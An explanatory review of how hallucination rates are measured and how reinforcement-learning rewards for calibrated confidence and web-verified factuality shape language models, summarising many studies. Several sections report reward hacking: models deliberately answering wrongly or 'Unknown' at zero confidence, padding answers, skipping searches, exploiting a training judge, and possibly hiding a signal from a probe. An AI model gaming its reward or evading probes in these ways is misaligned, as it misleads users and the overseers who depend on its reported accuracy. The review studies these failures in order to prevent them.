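The small model has a much lower hallucination rate, but more than half of the answers it does give are wrong. In practice, a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 8%. The two lowest rates, both 4%, belong to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. When Argon fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one only about once in 25 times. If its accuracy were 50%, 2% of all its replies would be wrong.

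The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, which gives a rate of 25%. A new version learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had abstained on. It now has 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, so its rate is 50%, even though users get 20 more correct answers and no more wrong ones.

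The net score avoids this problem, but it lets one correct answer cancel one wrong answer. Fable 5.2's current answers would score 43 with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, and −29 with a penalty of 9. Someone who needs answers that are at least 90% likely to be right would do better with no answers at all, unless the model abstained more when told about the higher penalty.

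## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Telling a model in its prompt how wrong answers will be penalized often has little effect on when it abstains, so researchers have tried building the penalty into training. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of these programs compare each attempt with a known answer, so developers need ground truth during training but not afterwards.

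Training a model to state calibrated confidence can improve its calibration, reduce its false answers or increase its knowledge, and these improvements are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 right and states 90% confidence every time. If training makes it state 40% instead, it is better calibrated, but 60 of its answers are still false. If it then abstains on 45 questions that it would have got wrong and 10 that it would have got right, it gives only 15 false answers, but it has learned no new facts. Its knowledge has increased only if it gets more than 40 right when it has to answer all 100 questions.

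### How right-or-wrong rewards produce overconfidence

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so it favors guessing over abstaining, as most benchmarks do. A correct answer also gets the same reward whether the model calls it certain or a guess, so nothing in training keeps the model's stated confidence accurate.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs that contain the answer. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has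 an error of 0.30.

Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. The error fell because accuracy rose, even though the model also became more confident. Its average confidence was about 93% before training. Afterwards, an error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy implies close to 100% confidence in practically every answer. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

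### A reward for honest confidence

In the alternative that Damani and colleagues propose, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence q with each answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared gap is the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is

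p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability, which earns p² on average. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
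| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The model still has a reason to be accurate, because its expected reward, p², rises with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so it never beats an honest attempt.

On HotpotQA, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, almost the same as ordinary training. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. On the six other datasets, RLCR's error was 0.21. A second model trained to predict which answers were right had slightly higher errors of 0.07 and 0.24, but it has to run alongside the model that answers. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward.

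RLCR did not reduce the number of wrong answers. On HotpotQA, 37.9% of answers were wrong after RLCR, compared with 37.0% after ordinary training. Users see fewer falsehoods presented as fact only if the system shows the model's confidence or withholds low-confidence answers.

### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the squared gap. For a stated confidence q, the logarithmic score adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, and it has no lower limit. A model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence earns 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence near zero, it earns about 0. Giving its best answer with calibrated confidence earns more only if that answer has at least a 65% chance of being right.

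Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They proved a condition for ruling it out when the scoring rule is proper: at a confidence near zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0. If a developer doubles the weight of the squared gap, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so deliberate errors earn more on average than honest attempts whenever p is below 50%. Even a reward with a lower limit can therefore be hacked if the penalty for miscalibration is too large compared with the reward for being right.

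The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards. The test questions come from HotpotQA, with some paragraphs removed, and from DeepMath, a set of math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| RLCR | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| RLCR with the squared gap doubled | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Right or wrong plus the log score | 20% | 2% | 0% |
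| Right or wrong plus about a fifth of the log score | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Squared gap only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On HotpotQA, the hackable rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions, where a genuine attempt is less likely to succeed. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, this reply replaced answers that would often have been right, although it is a good reply when the model cannot answer the question.

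The condition does not fully predict what happens in training. On another set of math problems, doubling the squared gap hardly affected accuracy. The light log score fails the condition, but only at confidences below about 0.5%, and it did no harm. Another reward meets the condition but punishes overconfidence especially heavily, and it reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%.

### Averaging over every threshold

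Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward from the confidence threshold t. Under one version of that scoring rule, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Suppose a system shows an answer if the model's confidence q is at least t and otherwise abstains, but the developer does not know which threshold each user will want. The solution is to average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

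- A correct answer earns q from the thresholds at which the system shows it, plus (1 − q²)/2 from those at which it abstains.
- A wrong answer earns only the (1 − q²)/2.

Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which are RLCR's rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for whatever threshold a user chooses later, if all thresholds are equally likely. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 leads to a log score with limits on how extreme the confidence can be.

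Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its accuracy was slightly higher than with right-or-wrong training (39.5% versus 36.1%), and its calibration error was lower (0.18 versus 0.56). The AUROC of the model's confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after right-or-wrong training and 0.71 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

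In the study, one version of the small model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207 on a measure of how much abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers. When all thresholds are equally likely, this measure equals the logarithm of the ratio of the model's average confidence in its right answers to its average confidence in its wrong ones. That ratio was 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, so it still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one over all thresholds, compared with 1.4 for the small model.

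Wu and colleagues also trained the model to state a confidence for each step of a solution. The training program checked only the final answer, so it had to combine the step confidences into one figure. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence, because ten steps at 80% give a wrong solution a reasonable-looking 11%. If the program uses the lowest confidence instead, a solution gets 11% only if the model gives at least one step 11%, which pushes the model to identify its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the AUROC was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with multiplication and 0.79 after training with the minimum.

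This works for math because the final answer depends on the steps. A supplier profile with 40 separate claims has no final answer that would reveal whether the claims are right, so developers would probably have to grade each claim.

### Following a threshold in the prompt

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method. They put a random threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model learned to ignore the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

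Suppose four of eight attempts are right and four are wrong. Each right attempt earns 1, and each wrong one earns −1 at a threshold of 50% or −9 at 90%. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation turns these rewards into +1 and −1 at both thresholds, so the heavier penalty has no effect. The penalty makes a difference only in groups that also contain an abstention, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

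The paper's method, RLEC, leaves out the division, so the wrong attempts count as −1 at a threshold of 50% and −5 at 90%. Without the division, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty t / (1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. This does not affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

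Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters were trained on math and HotpotQA, then tested on eight benchmarks. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The trained model therefore responds to the threshold, but its accuracy is still below the 90% requested. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for obscure facts, both models' accuracy fell short of the requested level by 37 to 38 points on average, and they would have scored better by always abstaining.

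Developers can also apply a threshold to the confidence that an RLCR model states. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, this method scored better than RLEC with the smaller model and worse with the larger one. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of ten points, so thresholds of 72% and 78% had the same effect.

### Learned abstention or a separate filter

A simpler approach gives every abstention the same reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions with rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know". On a test of only about 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but right answers also fell, from 65% to 48%. With the same rewards, a smaller model from IBM abstained on every question. On open-ended math, that model did not learn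 to abstain, because it almost never said "I don't know" before training and so there were hardly any abstentions to reward.

Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and train a separate filter to decide which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. They trained the filter on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. A simpler filter used the original model's P(True), adjusted with 500 graded answers. The table averages results for thresholds (t) of 65% and 85%, where a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and an abstention scores 0.

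| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among these | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Adjusted P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

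On TriviaQA, the trained filter let through more answers than the P(True) filter, with a lower error rate. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries that the filters were not trained on, every method scored worse than abstaining on every question.

Reinforcement learning produced a more cautious model, but results varied too much between runs to show which version worked best. The analysis by He and colleagues suggests one reason. Terven and colleagues used the same rewards as RLEC with b fixed at 1, a setting at which RLEC also failed to distinguish thresholds. With b at 1, the rewards for right and wrong attempts always differ by one point, so the threshold matters only in groups that contain an abstention.

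Errors in the answer key affect all these methods. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a listed answer. When they reviewed 150 responses, they judged 40 of the 62 that this rule had marked wrong to be right. They had not chosen the responses to be representative, and correcting these labels barely changed the filter's advantage. But a model trained on such labels learns to predict whether an answer will be marked right. If a quarter of right answers are marked wrong, RLCR's reward for an answer with an 80% chance of being true is highest at a stated confidence of 60%.

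### Abstaining with retrieved documents

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that answer questions using five retrieved Wikipedia passages. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Both rewards are reduced by half the squared difference between the answer's correctness and the average probability of its tokens. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. For example, if two of eight attempts abstain and only one of the other six is right, each abstention earns 0.44, because the model probably cannot answer the question. If five of the six are right, each abstention loses 0.44.

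The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, calculated from the study's published rates. TruthRL is an earlier method with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
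| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with the prompt alone, CalibraRL gave a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which is a clear improvement. Its rates of right and wrong answers were both about seven points lower than TruthRL's, so it is better than TruthRL only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than giving a right one. CalibraRL also reduced the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19. But the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly half the questions correctly from the same passages, so CalibraRL's caution substantially reduces the number of correct answers.

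### Transfer to new subjects

To test whether calibration carries over to other subjects, researchers train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated RLCR's math training to compare with their own method, and tested the model on SimpleQA, NQ-Open and TriviaQA. The last row of the table shows their result for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two rows are from Damani and colleagues, and the third from Wu and colleagues. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

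| Training → test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → six other sets | 53% → 56% | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Math → five other sets | 48% → 51% | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Math → SimpleQA | 6.2% → 5.8% | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |
| Math → three factual sets | 39% → 40% | 0.56 → 0.23 | 0.51 → 0.54 |

Calibration improved every time, while accuracy changed little. In the last row, the AUROC stayed close to chance, so the model had mostly learned to state lower confidence in all its answers. A user would have a better idea of how often the model is wrong, but not of which answers to doubt.

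Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable "meta-skill", and the SimpleQA result partly supports this. The model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was still far too high, averaging roughly 50% on answers that were right 6% of the time. If the system withheld every answer below 50% confidence, false answers would fall from at least 80% of all questions before training to at most 46% afterwards, although the model would not know any more facts.

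Calibration training can also reduce accuracy. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Lee and Lee measured math accuracy of 59.5% after training with a right-or-wrong reward and 52.1% after RLCR. Their method, RL-ARC, also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning, and penalizes high ratings when the answer is wrong. It reached 56.7%, with a lower calibration error than RLCR on both math and new subjects.

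### Training without correct answers

All these transfer tests used questions with known answers, because researchers cannot otherwise measure calibration. Questions that nobody can grade, such as why a server failed when the operator has since deleted its logs, are probably harder. The results on SimpleQA and NQ-Open suggest that a model will be overconfident on them if it was trained on easier questions.

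Damani and colleagues describe a check that needs no answer key. They ask the model a question several times, average its confidence in each distinct answer, and add up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. A model that gives a factory's opening year as 2017 with 80% confidence in some attempts and 2018 with 60% confidence in others is overconfident by at least 40 points in total. After RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On new subjects they exceeded 100%, but by less than after ordinary training. Like other consistency checks, this one misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

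Consistency can also replace the answer key in training. Zhang and colleagues mention RLKF, a 2024 method whose rewards come partly from consistency checks. RLCR's formula shows the risk of relying on consistency alone. Suppose c is 1 whenever an attempt matches the model's most common answer. The best confidence to state is then the share of attempts that match, and the average reward for the common answer is that share squared. A model that gives the same wrong birthday in 95% of its attempts gets the highest reward by stating 95% confidence, and training will make it give that birthday even more often.

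A developer could use a sample of graded answers to convert a model's consistency into a probability of being right. Terven and colleagues did this with P(True), but the conversion fitted on TriviaQA did not work well on NQ-Open. Even a good conversion would only lower the model's confidence in the wrong birthday. Teaching it the right one requires a reward that depends on information from outside the model, such as a document that gives the date.

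## Training with a verifier's verdict as the reward

A verifier that searches the web can bring outside information into training, even for questions with no answer key. As in training for calibrated confidence, the model attempts each question several times, and training favors the attempts with the highest rewards. But here the verifier looks for evidence on the claims in each answer, and a formula turns its verdicts into a single reward for that answer.

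Unless the model is a search agent, it never receives the verifier's evidence. Its only training signal is that some of its answers received higher rewards than others, so what it learns depends heavily on the reward formula.

### Three rewards for the same answer

Suppose a model writes a profile of Hartley Valves that makes ten claims. The verifier finds support for nine of them and a page that contradicts the tenth. The simplest reward is the share of supported claims, which is 0.90.

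Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combine that share with detail and relevance:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much relevance counts. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, the profile's reward is 0.82 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.94 if the judge prefers it.

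*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer gets 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents and 0 if it finds any, so the profile gets 0.

The table shows the reward the model would receive for changing the profile, assuming that the judge rates the first two versions above the original model's answer, but not the last three.

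| Answer | Share supported | Combined | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine supported claims, one contradicted | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0 |
| The same without the false claim | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Three easy claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1 |
| The first profile plus ten true claims about valves in general | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the false claim raises all three rewards. The share also rises with padding, and it is as high for three easy claims as for nine useful ones. The combined reward fixes the latter problem, but it relies on the judge to catch padding. If the judge overlooks the padding, the padded profile scores 1.03, which is higher than the original's score.

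The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for padding, but it strongly favors short answers, because each added claim lowers the expected reward unless it is certain to pass. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims earns the reward 35% of the time, and an answer with three claims earns it 73% of the time.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore as the verifier. VeriScore extracts the checkable claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence on each. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so they rewrote it to take less than five seconds.

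They then tested different weights on six sets of questions that need long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
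| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward with the best factual scores produced the least useful answers, because the model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A verifier that checks each claim separately gives such an answer a very high score.

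The relevance term largely prevented this. For their main model, the researchers set the weight on detail to zero, so the reward used only the share and relevance. The model's share of unsupported claims fell by 23 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this training method and four others. With a tenth of the published training, the share of supported claims rose only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general questions, and the number of supported claims per answer fell. They point out that these results don't test the method with its full training.

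They also trained one model with each of the five methods and compared the results on the same questions. The model trained with the Meta method was slightly more factual than the untrained model. Another model also scored higher, but the gain was misleading because it answered in a word or a sentence. None of the others was significantly more factual. On SimpleQA, the model trained with the Meta method abstained on 41% of the questions, compared with 81% for the untrained model. Right answers rose from 3% to 5%, but wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%. The reward may not have caused most of this change, since Amatya and colleagues found that the supervised training before it largely sets the format and length of answers. Still, a developer who tested only long answers would have missed the change.

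### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, they stored up to ten web pages for each question. A program then picked the most relevant passages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the whole answer with these passages in one step. This made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore, which checks each claim separately.

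The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model before training, after training on its VeriScore, and after training with the all-or-nothing reward. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to rate answers to everyday requests.

| | Before | VeriScore | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Wrong claims, other long answers | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
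| Wrong answers, graduate-level science | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten skill benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Training taught the model almost no new facts, but it made the model much better at leaving out what it did not know. The average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so wrong claims fell from about 21 per biography to 5. On PopQA, the trained model abstained on 55% of the questions, but right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

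This is one of the strongest results for any method that trains without an answer key, but it has two caveats. The comparison reward was VeriScore without the relevance term that Meta's researchers had found necessary, so the all-or-nothing reward was not tested against the best version of the alternative. Training also stopped if the score on any of the ten skill benchmarks fell by more than 10%, which makes good final scores on them less surprising.

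The result also depends on the KL penalty, a second term in training that penalizes large departures from the model's original behavior. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model began to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found that a stricter all-or-nothing reward reduces the useful content in answers. This reward is 0 if the judge finds any sentence unsupported, even if nothing contradicts it. They wrote a checklist of key points for each question and measured how many of them the answers covered. The soft reward in the table gives 50% of its weight to having no unsupported sentence, 40% to covering the checklist and 10% to relevance.

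| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Soft reward | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 21% | 36% | 19.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 51% | 16% | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 15% | 53% | 34.5 |
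| Soft reward | 38% | 46% | 17.8 |

In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers got shorter so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The all-or-nothing reward also cut the Qwen model's win rate in creative writing from 21% to 11%. The soft reward avoided these losses, but on Qwen it kept less than a third of the improvement in support.

The two studies differ partly because of how they treat claims for which the verifier finds no evidence. If a response containing such claims gets no reward, training encourages the model to omit true but obscure facts along with false ones.

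### Internal features as rewards

Searching the web to check every claim in every training answer is expensive. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that needs no live search. It uses a checklist of verified facts that the original model could already state, along with a trained model that estimates truthfulness.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on the model's own activations. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Their system works as follows:

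1. While Google's Gemma 3 12B writes an answer, one probe marks the factual claims and another estimates whether each is invented.
2. If a claim looks invented, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A probe trained on graded retractions or corrections scores the result, and this score becomes the main part of the reward.

The probes learned from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labeled using web search. Running the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini grade everything would have cost an estimated $344,000.

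The system reduced hallucinated claims by 58%. For every 100 such claims the original model made, the trained model made 90 on its own. Inserting corrections into the text during writing prevented another 35, apparently because the model wrote more carefully after seeing them. Another 13 were corrected or retracted, leaving 42. Most of the benefit therefore requires running the probes and inserting corrections whenever the model is in use. Choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections each time increased the reduction only slightly. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinated claims by roughly 31% without any training.

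Without the inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. A more serious risk is that training against a probe teaches a model to hide the signal the probe detects. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which the trained model could influence only through its text. After training, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations, so the model showed no sign of hiding the signal, though longer training might change this.

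### Rewards for search agents

Developers usually train search agents with an answer key and a right-or-wrong reward, as *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) points out that rewards based only on the outcome also reinforce trajectories that reach the right answer through shortcuts or hallucinated steps. It adds a reward for agents that establish, with citations, the facts that lead to the answer.

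An agent can also learn to skip the search. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an experiment on customer-support agents whose reward combined the precision and coverage of their claims. In early runs, the agents nearly stopped consulting the company's knowledge base. The researchers then added a retrieval bonus of

0.2 × p × q

where p is the answer's precision and q is the share of the relevant sections that the agent retrieved. They capped the total reward at 1. The agents retrieved more relevant sections and hallucinated slightly less.

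Doubling the bonus to 0.4 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%, perhaps because the total reward is capped at 1. Suppose an answer's precision and basic reward are both 0.8, and the agent retrieved everything relevant. With the smaller bonus, the total reward is 0.96, so removing the remaining errors would still raise it. With the larger bonus, the total would be 1.12, which the cap reduces to 1, so removing the errors would not raise it further.

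### Other ways to game the reward

Short answers, padding and skipped searches can all raise a reward without making a model more truthful. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a simple remedy for padding, which is to subtract a fixed penalty ε for every claim. A correct claim then earns 1 − ε and a wrong one −ε, so a claim with probability p of being correct earns p − ε on average. Making a claim raises the expected reward only if p is above ε, so the penalty works like the confidence threshold for abstaining. With ε at 0.5, the Hartley profile earns 9 − 5 = 4. Padding with true claims can still raise the total, so this reward also needs some check of relevance.

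A model can also make claims that the search cannot test. If the reward penalizes only contradictions, "Hartley Valves' founder kept bees" does not lower the reward when no page mentions the founder's hobbies. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their stored pages by searching for a reference answer to each question, so those pages may not cover a claim the trained model invents. Stored pages also go out of date, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a verifier using a fixed set of pages can approve an answer that was right when the pages were collected but is now wrong.

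Penalizing every unsupported claim closes this loophole but also penalizes many true claims. Amatya and colleagues checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where both checkers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A developer could penalize untestable claims less than contradicted ones, but the right penalty depends on how many of the untestable claims are false, which the verifier cannot measure.

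Style can also sway LLM judges. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward, the share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Even when their verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier scored higher. A yes-no verdict reduces this problem because better style cannot earn partial credit, but a persuasive answer might still cause the verifier to miss an error entirely.

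An agent that chooses its own sources can also be rewarded for a mistake. If the verifier reads only the pages the agent cites, a page that repeats the mistake earns the agent as much reward as a correct one. Having the verifier run its own search partly prevents this. *FALCA* (2026) pairs a search agent with a second agent, the falsifier, which uses the same search tools to look for contradictions. This should expose a source that other pages dispute, but not an error that the whole collection repeats. To test how an agent handles such errors, developers could replace a good page with a plausible false one, as in Huang's retrieval tests.

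### When the same verifier trains and tests the model

If the same verifier supplies the reward and measures the result, the measured error rate can fall while the true error rate stays the same. Suppose 30 of every 100 claims are false and the verifier detects 80% of them, so the measured error rate is 24%. If training then changes the wording so that the verifier detects only 40% of the false claims, the measured rate falls to 12%, although 30 of every 100 claims are still false.

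Grading the same answers with a different judge can reveal this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. A constant gap may mean only that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The method fails if both judges have the weakness that the model exploits, which could well happen because models often share errors.

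*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three outside judges and found that stronger training verifiers reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. When the rubric omitted important kinds of failure, judges that used it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Changing only the judge and keeping the same rubric would not have revealed this.

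The factuality studies vary in how well they separate training from testing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore's method in both training and the final evaluation, but with different models checking the claims. They did not have people check the results because they expected this to cost about $4 per answer. Prasad and colleagues used the same Gemini prompts and tools to label the probes' training data and to grade the finished system, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could count as an improvement. They also checked examples by hand.

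Changing the source of evidence is another useful test. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed, although the true share of false claims was the same. An improvement that disappears with a different search engine or collection of documents may reflect the verifier more than the model.

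The most reliable check is to have people audit a new sample of claims after training, without seeing the verifier's verdicts. In the example, an audit of 200 random claims should find about 60 false ones both before and after training. An audit from before training cannot correct the later score, because training has changed how many false claims the verifier catches. Developers should also record the number of claims, answer length, abstention rate and relevance, since a lower error rate means little if the model has stopped answering the question.

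### What laboratories report

AI companies publish factual error rates in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. These rates depend heavily on whether the model can search the web. For example, web search nearly doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA. In its card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI compared the agent with its o3 model with browsing, and noted that o3 did better than in its own card, which had tested it without browsing.

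In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". According to Aigazine, an online outlet, the card for the later GPT-5.2 gives the following figures for prompts modeled on real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access checked the answers.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
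| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40%, but the figures range from 21 to 47%, depending on the measure and which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, so part of the latest gain only made up for that decline.

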